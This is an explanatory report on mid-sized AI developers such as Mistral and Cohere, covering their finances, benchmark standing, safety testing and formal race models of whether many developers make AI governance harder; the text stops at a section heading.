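# Mistral, Cohere and other mid-sized AI developers: their safety practices and their place in AI governance

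## Who the mid-sized developers are

Mid-sized AI developers are companies that train their own general-purpose AI models but trail the leading laboratories in capability, money and computing power. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing documents, without separate training for each. The leading laboratories, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models, and the current level of the best models is called the frontier. The best-known mid-sized developers outside the United States and China are Mistral, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto. Smaller peers work in Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

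People disagree about the place of mid-sized developers in AI governance. Some think that having many separate developers makes AI harder to govern, since regulators have more companies to watch. Others see a market with many developers as protection against a few firms setting the rules for everyone. A third view, between these two, is that a company's duties should depend on the scale of its models or its business. How well each view fits depends on facts about the companies, starting with their finances and the strength of their models.

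### Who counts and who does not

The group as defined here leaves out American and Chinese companies, and the reason is political rather than technical. On general tests some Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, sit only a little above Mistral. But they are at home in one of the two countries competing for the lead. Mistral and Cohere belong to what Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, described as a third group of countries, which want AI systems of their own as an alternative to both. A middle power in this sense has weight in AI markets or regulation but hosts no developer at the frontier. Goldman cites Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, on why the position is awkward: such countries need a niche to profit from AI growth, they get much of their computing hardware through supply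 chains that the United States and China control, and they need foreign tools to defend themselves against AI-powered threats. (Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but it is part of an American company and counts as a leading laboratory.)

The other half of the definition is that the company trains general-purpose models, which excludes several well-known European firms. DeepL specialises in translation, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Axelera AI designs chips. It also excludes companies that only sell services on top of someone else's model, which costs much less than training one. Mistral does a little of this itself. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page lists GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, among the models that Mistral serves. Good Chinese models are free to download, but Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, gave a commercial reason to keep training in Mint's *Mistral’s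 €3 billion open AI bet*. He said that customers want to know they will have a better model in a year's time, and that Mistral can promise this only if it builds the model.

### Mistral

Mistral began in 2023. Its founders include Arthur Mensch and Guillaume Lample, the chief scientist. It sells to companies and governments, and it has built that business on open-weight models.

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. A developer with closed weights keeps them on its own servers and lets customers send in requests. A developer that releases open weights publishes the file, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Suppose that a hospital installs such a model on its own machines and uses it on patient records. No foreign supplier can then read the records or switch the model off. By the same token Mistral cannot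 see what the hospital does with the model, and it cannot recall the file if someone later finds the model dangerous. (Open source, strictly speaking, asks for more than the weights, for instance the code that produced them. Companies and journalists often use the two terms as if they meant the same.)

Mistral opened Large 4, its newest large model, to customers on 6 October 2026, at first only through its own servers. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, it monitored access during this preview and automatically blocked malicious requests, particularly those aimed at cyberattacks, while selected security firms and state authorities tested the model's cyber skills in more depth through a private channel. Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October, and Artificial Analysis now lists the finished model as open. Mistral's filters can't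 block requests to copies running on other people's servers. Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice-president, presented this loss of control as a benefit, because nobody can cut off access to a model whose copies are all over the internet. The compressed versions need four to eight of Nvidia's current data-centre chips, which is modest by industry standards.

Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* reports that the company raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money. Its valuation a year earlier was €11.7 billion, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*. CNA's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* reports that Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, said the company was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue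 by the end of 2026, from more than 125 corporate customers. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of contracts at their current rate, not audited turnover, and the $1 billion is a forecast. The same article gives valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI, so investors valued Anthropic at about forty times as much as Mistral.

Samsung Electronics, the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, whose backers include the European Commission, led Mistral's September round. Funds and accounts managed by BlackRock and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg joined as new investors. The Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, led the previous round and uses Mistral's models in its products and research. American investors held less than 30 percent of Mistral when Mensch testified before a French commission of inquiry, as reported in The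 Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. He told the commission that Mistral would have preferred European capital but could not find enough. Mistral has no plans for a sale and intends to list its shares eventually.

Mistral rents part of its computing power and is building the rest. It plans a data centre in Sweden, and Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's infrastructure in Europe, which makes Mistral a supplier of computing as well as a buyer. It is unclear how fast Mistral's own capacity will grow. Mensch told reporters that the company wants in the long run to "fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves", and that the amount it owns would grow "around 100% in the next five years". The Paypers took this to mean that owned capacity will double, which would be slow for a company that wants to train much larger models. Given his long-run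 goal, Mensch may just as well have meant that the owned share will approach 100 percent.

### Cohere

Former Google researchers founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. One of them, chief executive Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cohere sells to businesses and public bodies rather than to consumers, and it has mostly not competed to build the largest model. In BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian*, Frosst described the company's strategy as building smaller language models and adapting them to the needs of particular firms. Its Command models run inside a customer's own computing environment. On top of these models, Cohere sells North, a platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

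Cohere has less revenue than Mistral, though its valuation has caught up. It reported $240 million of annual recurring revenue for 2025. In its funding announcement of 29 October 2026, Cohere (2026) claimed growth of 165 percent over the year to the end of September and a total of 300 customers, but gave no new dollar figure. If recurring revenue in September 2025 was no higher than the $240 million reported for that year, it was at most about $640 million a year later, and probably less.

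The October announcement covered the first part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion. A Cohere spokesperson told BetaKit that most of the money was secure. If Cohere raises the full amount, it will be valued at C$35.7 billion, up from US$7 billion in August 2025. *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*, a German news report of November 2026, puts the Canadian government's C$1.6 billion share of the round at about €1 billion. At that rate, Cohere's target valuation is about €22 billion, nearly the same as Mistral's. Gomez said the financing would make Cohere "the largest AI company outside of the United States". That depends on whether the round reaches its target and on what counts as an AI company.

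The lead investor in Cohere's Series E is Schwarz Group, the German retail group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Nvidia, the American chip maker, and Prosperity7 Ventures, which belongs to Saudi Aramco, are returning shareholders. The Canadian government is a new shareholder and will buy its stake through a state holding company, in stages tied to milestones, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. If it invests the full C$1.6 billion at the announced price, it will own about 4.5 percent. Cohere had more than 800 employees at the time and promised over 1,000 new technology jobs in Canada by 2030. It plans to spend the new money on models, products for regulated industries and long-term computing capacity.

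Both companies sell what the industry calls sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing infrastructure that a country or its firms can control without depending on foreign suppliers. Demand for it rose in June 2026, when the United States limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models. Neither company fully delivers it yet. Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia chips and has a large contract with Microsoft, and Nvidia owns part of Cohere. They can offer control over the model and the data today, but the hardware still comes from abroad.

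### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Schwarz Group is also the reason for Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that was once Germany's main hope for a national AI developer. The two companies announced the plan on 24 April 2026, subject to the consent of shareholders and authorities. They did not give a valuation, but ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse* cites a Financial Times figure of about $20 billion for the combined group. Cohere had been valued at $7 billion eight months earlier, and Aleph Alpha's latest public accounts, for 2023, showed revenue of less than €1 million. Most of the $20 billion was therefore presumably a forecast of what investors would soon pay for Cohere.

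*Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the announcement from Schwarz Group's technology division, Schwarz Digits, describes the group's €500 million as structured financing for Cohere's next funding round, which opened in October. Reports often present the money as part of the purchase instead. Structured financing usually means that the investor gets special terms or mixes shares with debt. Schwarz Group has several roles in the deal. It was a major shareholder and a customer of Aleph Alpha, it leads the investment in Cohere, and the combined company will run on its cloud service, STACKIT. The group also needs tenants for a German data-centre campus, in which it is investing between €11 billion and €13 billion and which will hold up to 100,000 AI chips.

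On 16 September 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a definitive agreement to combine. According to Marchandon's Reuters article, *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*, the company will keep the Cohere name and have head offices in Toronto and Berlin, while Heidelberg concentrates on research. Ilhan Scheer, co-chief of Aleph Alpha, will become Cohere's chief operating officer. There was no updated price, and regulators still had to approve the deal.

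Thomas Hutton, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the merger was technically an acquisition by Cohere, though he expected the two sides to share power because German investors supply the capital and political backing. NewsBreak's *Germany investing symbolic €1 stake in Canadian AI firm Cohere* calls it in effect a takeover.

The merger had probably not closed by late November 2026. The companies expected to complete it within the year, and BetaKit described it as in its final stages at the end of October. On 26 November the German government confirmed that it would take a stake for a symbolic €1 in return for guarantees about jobs, research and investment in Germany. Neither company appears to have announced completion by then.

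The deal removes less competition than would be expected from a merger, because Aleph Alpha had already stepped back from frontier models and turned to software that helps organisations use AI, although Scheer still spoke in April of developing specialised language models for Europe. Cohere gains customers in German ministries and industry. Roughly the same number of companies outside the United States and China still try to train large general-purpose models.

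### Developers in Asia and the Middle East

The rest of the group is harder to describe confidently because its members differ more from one another and less is on record about their current models and finances. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded by former Google researchers, aims to build domestic AI infrastructure for Japan. AI21 Labs, in Israel, was reportedly exploring its strategic options in April 2026, which often means looking for a buyer or partner. G42, in the United Arab Emirates, invests heavily in data centres and computing power and is at least as much an infrastructure company as a model developer. Goldman mentions all three companies in her survey of the middle powers, along with a large state-led programme in South Korea.

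In South Korea, the internet company Naver and the LG group's laboratory, LG AI Research, have released their own language models and fit the definition. The same is true of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, although it is a government research centre, not a company. The rest of this report focuses mostly on Mistral and Cohere because they have the most money of the group and the longest public record on safety and regulation.

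### How far behind the models are

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, is a convenient measure of the distance. It combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge). The tests are mostly text and entirely in English. The language matters a little here because many of Mistral's and Cohere's customers work in French or German. The firm measures multilingual performance separately.

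Version 5.0 of the index appeared on 28 October 2026. The finished Large 4 scores 26 on it in its strongest setting. When the version launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The scores in the table come from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), except for Mistral's, which Sebastian Raschka lists in his public gallery of language models.

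| Model | Developer | Score, version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (United States) | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic (United States) | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 26 |

The preview of Large 4 scored 38 in early October on version 4.3.2 of the index, and that figure is still in circulation. The same preview now scores 25 because the new version has harder tests and gives 60 percent of its weight to private questions or hidden answers, which developers cannot train for. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so setting 38 against 58 understates the gap.

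The gap is widest in technical work. In Raschka's breakdown, Large 4 scores about 41 in knowledge work and 32 in general knowledge, but 19 in coding and 13 in science. The leader's score does not come only from spending more on each answer. In its cheapest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 drops 23 points to about 35 and costs $0.98 per task, while Large 4 scores 26 at $2.06 per task. Mistral has still improved quickly. Its previous flagship on the index, Medium 3.5, scores 5 on the current tests.

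When the preview of Mistral's Large 4 appeared, Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. That placed it above every Cohere model on Artificial Analysis's index at the time. A company that sells small models for particular jobs would answer that its customers want something other than the highest score on that index.

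Part of the reason for the gap is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. Six times 10¹¹ times 10¹³ is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and then only the active ones count in the formula. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, of which some 49 billion are active, so it costs far less to train than its size suggests. Journal du Net describes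 the group of chips that Mistral used as extremely small. Legislators also use training compute, as a rough sign of which models deserve extra duties, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists.

### Testing for danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could contribute to severe damage, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. A general index does not measure this. In a simple case, testers set up a computer with a known security flaw, cut it off from the internet, ask the model to break in, and count how often it succeeds. They usually also test the model with its refusals switched off, to find out whether it can do tasks it would otherwise refuse.

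Large 4 shows why a separate test is useful. On one cybersecurity test, CyberGym-E2E-AA, the preview scored 82 percent, which Mistral called the highest result of any model. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored 0 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 percent, but both American models refused some of the tasks, so their scores reflect refusal as well as ability. On DeepsecBench-AA, another test in the same set, Large 4 scored 16 percent, compared with 27 percent for Opus 5.5 and 37 percent for Astra. These results suggest that Large 4 is strong at some cyber tasks, weaker at others, and less likely to refuse them.

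A test result changes nothing unless the developer has decided beforehand how to respond. Developers set out these decisions in a safety framework, a published policy that names the severe risks they test for, the results that trigger action, and the action they will take. For instance, a developer might commit to checking before each release whether a new model gives an untrained person real help in growing a dangerous virus, and to holding back any model that does until safeguards are in place. A company with closed weights has some room for error because it can add a filter or withdraw the model after release, but a company that publishes its weights has to get the decision right before release.

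## The argument that many developers weaken governance

A developer that publishes its model's weights makes that decision for everyone, because the weights stay in circulation even if other companies or governments object. The more developers there are, the more often one of them faces that decision. This is one version of the worry that AI is becoming too fragmented. People also use "fragmented" to complain about incompatible technical systems and conflicting laws, and evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

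### Three claims under one word

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, which the paper calls greater fragmentation, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

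*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that technical systems are fragmented, with competing standards, certificates and assurance methods and no agreement to recognise one another's results. Organisations have to pick one standard or build complicated connections between several. *Position* (2026), which calls for common AI protocols, proposes a minimal machine-readable format for describing a system's risks. It warns that without a shared baseline, companies will keep looking for the easiest rules.

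Others mean the number of legal regimes. Fritz and Giardini, who run a database of digital rules called the Digital Policy Alert, compared 11 AI rulebooks and found that governments with the same principles still impose different duties. After an accident, for example, a company may have to notify several authorities, each with its own deadline and list of required facts, when it should be limiting the damage. In *AI Innovation Concentration and the Governance Challenge*, Lippoldt (2024) also worried about the cost of misaligned rules and proposed that one international body lead cooperation among regulators.

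These claims can conflict. Fritz and Giardini argue that divergent rules hurt small firms most, since they have less to spend on compliance, and that perhaps only large firms will be able to operate everywhere. If so, having many legal regimes reduces the number of developers, and someone worried only that there are too many developers would have some reason to favor divergent rules.

### More parties, more to watch

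The simplest argument against having many developers is that agreements become harder to reach as their number grows. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes AI development as the work of a large and growing number of independent actors, none of which can coordinate the rest. Suppose that a pact to hold back models with dangerous biological skills takes effect only if every developer signs, and that each developer independently has a 95 percent chance of signing. The pact would have an 81 percent chance of taking effect with 4 developers, but only a 36 percent chance with 20. This example overstates the difficulty, because many agreements work without every signature. A pact among the few developers near the frontier would still cover the most capable models if a company far behind them refused to sign.

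Someone also has to check that the signatories comply. If developers had to check on one another, 4 of them would form 6 pairs and 20 would form 190. With a common inspector, the work would grow only in proportion to the number of developers.

Estimates of how many AI developers need watching depend heavily on what is counted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and warns that the least careful may reach AGI first. But a programme can aim for AGI without having the means to build it, and for severe risks the developers that matter are those with the means. This group is smaller. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues observe in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) that, until at least the end of 2024, only a small number of countries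 and large technology companies had the money and data to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI products.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the argument from competitive pressure mathematically. In its model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

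A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain and the loss are equal, that is, when es/µ = 1/n. This gives

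s = µ / (e × n), and risk of disaster = 1 − µ / (e × n),

as long as µ is below e × n. If µ is higher, all teams take full precautions. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is zero for two teams, 50 percent for four and 90 percent for twenty. Extra teams make carelessness cheaper: each team is less likely to win in any case, so it expects to bear the cost of its own corner-cutting less often, while the benefit stays the same.

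The risk also rises with the number of teams when all capabilities are public. The strongest team then always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, capped at full safety. With more teams, the runner-up is usually closer. Using the same values as before, the risk is 42 percent for two teams and 61 percent for four. Public benchmarks probably bring real developers closer to this case than to total ignorance. But the leader's safety depends only on the team directly behind it, so a company known to be in fifth or tenth place, roughly where Mistral and Cohere are, has no effect on how careful the leader is.

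When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can even reduce the risk. Weak teams gamble, while strong teams have no need to. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56 percent with two teams and 72 percent with five. At µ = 5, it is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Five teams become safer than two at a µ of about 3.8.

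Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge would usually help. Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha is barely an example, because it removes so little competition. They also call their model a simplification, and two of its assumptions limit how well it applies to mid-sized developers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out the first, that a disaster hurts all firms equally. The second is that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. But a company that publishes a model useful to attackers can do harm whatever its position in the race.

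### Do the results hold up in newer models?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with firms that divide resources between speed and safety. They also identify a critical number of firms above which companies keep racing even though they expect to lose by building AGI. Dziuda explained the logic in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether it took part or not, so it may as well take part and hope to win. When there are few firms, however, extra money for each of them can make the race safer. An additional developer can help too, if it is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed and so encourages private competitors to be more careful. (A government stake in a commercial company such as Cohere is something else.)

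The assumption of a fixed pool of resources is doubtful for mid-sized developers. The public money behind Mistral and Cohere, for example, would probably not otherwise have paid for safety work at Anthropic. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops the assumption and gives each added lab its own computing power. Its model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable.

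| Racing labs | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of competition until three labs behaved accordingly, so these figures are not forecasts. The model adds the comparison between rows, which depends on how danger grows with the number of labs. In the table, total danger at any given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own danger, the competitive pressure on each peaks at three labs and then declines, so labs may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in all the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five.

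A rule that bound all three labs would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent. If only one lab slowed to the same pace, its rivals would reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent and the risk would fall to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will follow a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize.

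Labs start out equal in Gan's model, but its formula for dividing the prize can be applied roughly to unequal labs. A lab one year behind two level leaders would still win the commercial prize about 17 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level. So a trailing developer adds some pressure if it is competing for the same prize. Cohere mostly competes for different business, since it makes small models for particular firms.

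A company that is behind may also act less safely than one that is ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe option that built up a risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. Players also tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice. The finding comes from exploratory analyses of a simple game, and a company, unlike the players, has lawyers, customers and a board, so it is only weak evidence of how Mistral would act under pressure.

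Competition can also improve safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that liability, coordination and demand for reliable systems can change the outcome of a race. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because a safer product is often a better one. But it also finds that frontier companies neglect the research needed to prevent rare catastrophes. This seems right, since a bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its records but has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help strangers grow a virus.

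### One release is enough

Competitive pressure is unnecessary for the next problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, assume that all parties want only the common good. Each of N agents can take some action alone, such as publishing a discovery, and each estimates independently whether it would do more good than harm. If the action is in fact harmful, the most optimistic agent may still misjudge it and go ahead. Call p the chance that any one agent makes this mistake. Then

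chance that someone acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In their example, the action has a true value of −1, and the agents' errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly approves the action 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent approves is about 50 percent with four agents, 58 percent with five and 97 percent with twenty. This chance rises even though no agent is biased or greedy, because adding agents tends to raise the highest estimate, and the action goes ahead if any one agent approves it.

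The paper's historical example is the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication would.

Open weights fit this model better than most things, since any capable developer can publish them without permission. The model's assumption that agents are unselfish fits badly. Correcting it makes the problem worse, because a company that earns money or attention from a release is likely to err on the side of releasing.

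Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents pool their information, vote and respect the result, or demand a margin of safety before acting. Under one set of assumptions, a lone agent would act if it estimated the action's value at anything above zero, but two agents should each act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1. American biologists showed something like collective restraint in 1974, when they suspended work on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar could agree on guidelines. Deferring to the law also works within one country, but between countries it recreates the problem, because one permissive country is enough to allow the action. If France forbade the release of a model and another country allowed it, people in France could still download the file.

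One objection is that deferring to the group would have stopped a lot of good things. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, lists people who acted against the opinion of those around them and were right, including Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that society already discourages lone action enough, and that the dangers of weapons technology are well known, so well-meaning mistakes are a minor factor. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the historical point, and say the curse may even have done good on balance by offsetting too much conformity. I think most readers would side with the essay on the release of an ordinary language model. Its argument is weaker for a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, because a single wrong release could outweigh many useful ones.

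### A worked example, and how it changes

If each developer independently has a 2 percent chance of making a harmful release in a given year, the chance of at least one such release is 7.8 percent with four developers (1 − 0.98⁴) and 33 percent with twenty (1 − 0.98²⁰).

Much of that increase depends on treating all developers as equally dangerous. If four leading laboratories keep their 2 percent chance and sixteen weaker developers have 0.1 percent each, because their models can do less damage, the total is 9.2 percent, only slightly more than with the four laboratories alone. Trailing the frontier may not lower the risk that much, however. A small group can also be more dangerous than a large one. If three developers have a 0.1 percent chance each and a reckless fourth has 20 percent, the total is 20 percent, well over twice the figure for four equal developers. A regulator would do better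 to find the reckless developer than to reduce the number of developers.

Whether the developers' risks are independent matters just as much. Suppose all twenty developers use the same safety test, and the test fails in one year out of ten. In that year each developer has a 20 percent chance of a harmful release, and in other years none. Each developer's average chance is still 2 percent a year, but the chance of at least one harmful release falls to 9.9 percent, from 33 percent if the risks were independent. This is not an improvement, because the expected number of harmful releases is still 0.4 a year, and about four now come together in the bad year, when the authorities are least able to cope.

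Developers also react to one another. If competition among the twenty increased each one's chance from 2 to 3 percent, the combined chance would rise to 46 percent. An early accident that frightened the others into testing more carefully would lower it.

The example also assumes that the risk comes from each company rather than from each release. If it comes from each release, four companies with five releases each together run the same 33 percent risk as twenty companies with one release each. Having more developers increases the danger only to the extent that it leads to more risky decisions, or worse ones.

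### Many technical systems

The difficulties with technical systems begin after release. A test result holds for a particular combination of weights, instructions, filters and connected tools. When outside specialists examined the preview of Mistral's Large 4, it ran on Mistral's servers. A customer who later downloads the model can compress it, remove the filters or train it further, and the modified model may behave differently from the one the specialists tested. Kerry and colleagues note that a model's abilities can grow after release when third parties train it on their own data, which makes it hard to tell where in the chain a risk arose. Repeating the full tests for every copy would be unworkable. A regulator could require new tests after large changes, but it would first have to learn of those changes.

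Incident reports have a similar weakness. Somebody has to notice the fault, know which model caused it and tell the right authority. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has records of what users asked and what the model answered, but when a hospital runs the model privately, only the hospital has those records. If three banks run modified copies of one model under different names, and all the copies share a security flaw, their reports may look like three unrelated accidents. A common format that recorded which original model a copy came from would help, and the shared baseline proposed in *Position* could include that information. *Position* adds that the format would be only as good as the tests behind it, and that AI systems are hard to test because they are opaque and change over time.

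The biggest loss is in monitoring. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can spot an attacker who spreads a task over many accounts and block all those accounts. When customers run private copies, nobody can see all the activity. Cohere's privately run models raise this problem even without open weights, and the privacy is part of what its customers pay for.

This problem has little to do with the number of developers. One company with a popular open model can end up with thousands of private and modified copies in use, whereas if twenty companies offered only closed models, an authority could request records from each of them. Common record formats and duties on whoever operates a copy might fix the problem, but mergers would not.

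### The case for distributed governance

Kerry and colleagues favour a network of overlapping bodies to govern AI, made up of national regulators, standards organisations, safety institutes, expert panels and groups of allied states. They think a central body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would be premature and poorly suited to a technology that changes so quickly. Some bodies in the network will duplicate work, and some will fail. But because their work overlaps, one failure need not bring down the whole system, and governments can see which approach works best.

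Their main example is the internet, which has no central governing body. A loose group of organisations sets its technical standards with limited government involvement, and this has worked for decades. They admit that the comparison is also a warning, since the internet spread harmful material and its engineers had to add security and privacy later. AI also raises many more public policy questions than routing data does.

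*From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds the political advantage that when several bodies can block a decision, it is harder to manipulate them all. But any of these bodies could also block a sensible agreement. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since one participant can prevent what the others want, and give UN Security Council vetoes as an example. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by dividing the work. States would coordinate to prevent catastrophic concentrations of power and protect basic rights, but would experiment separately on other matters.

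The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats incompatible rules as a fact that companies must adapt to. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that overlapping bodies suit commercial AI but that military and strategic development divides between rival blocs, which better institutions will not bring together. This would seriously limit what overlapping bodies can achieve if the most dangerous systems turn out to be strategic ones. Mid-sized developers sell mainly to companies and public bodies, so most of their work today is commercial.

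These points address the complaint about many legal regimes much better than the complaint about many developers. Twenty regulators with overlapping powers do not by themselves slow a race among five companies. Addressing the complaint about developers requires considering what would happen if there were fewer of them.

### What concentration costs

A regulator that oversees two or three very large companies has fewer companies to deal with, but it is also in a weaker position. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes how research, data and staff have moved from public institutions to companies. Of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022, industry released all but three. Most states hesitate to regulate for fear of driving innovation elsewhere, and when the largest companies ask for rules, it is partly because they hope favorable ones will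 secure their position and raise their competitors' costs. This is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to direct the authority that should control it.

Bueno de Mesquita gave UChicago News a kinder explanation, that a company may want common rules because they free it from the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company can have both motives, and a regulator can't easily tell them apart from outside. But the regulator can ask a smaller competitor what a proposed rule would cost, though that competitor has its own interests too. The next section covers Mistral's and Cohere's positions on regulation.

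Concentration also creates a single point of failure. If one company supplies the model that most hospitals, banks and ministries use, a flaw that its testers miss affects them all at once. So does a political decision to cut off access, as foreign customers of Anthropic found in June 2026. Having several developers gives some protection, but only if their methods differ. Companies that train on similar data and rely on the same tests may miss the same flaws, as the twenty developers with one faulty test did.

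Concentration would not necessarily end the race either. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that merging all Western efforts would reduce racing among them, "but maybe not a lot", since well-regulated projects might instead compete to be safest. China would also remain a competitor. Developers could reduce the pressure to race without merging. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that separate companies cooperate on safety research, and Armstrong and colleagues note that trust and shared technology lower the enmity in their model. Gan goes furthest, arguing that if every lab published every finding about capabilities at once, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Mistral's releases fall well short of this because they come after a delay and the labs ahead of Mistral do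 not reciprocate.

Bostrom and colleagues also mention Condorcet's jury theorem, which favours larger numbers. If people judge independently and each is right more often than not, their majority judgement becomes more reliable as the group grows. The unilateralist's curse arises because the most optimistic member acts alone. Twenty developers would therefore be safer than one that answered only to itself if each had to submit a dangerous model to the others' tests and accept a majority verdict before releasing it.

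## What Mistral and Cohere argue

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic asked the leading laboratories to let outsiders inspect their work and to slow down together. A day later, Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the plan a cartel. By the end of the month, Arthur Mensch of Mistral had dismissed the American safety debate as a cover for careless companies. The two men object to different things, and neither thinks AI is harmless.

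### The pacing proposal

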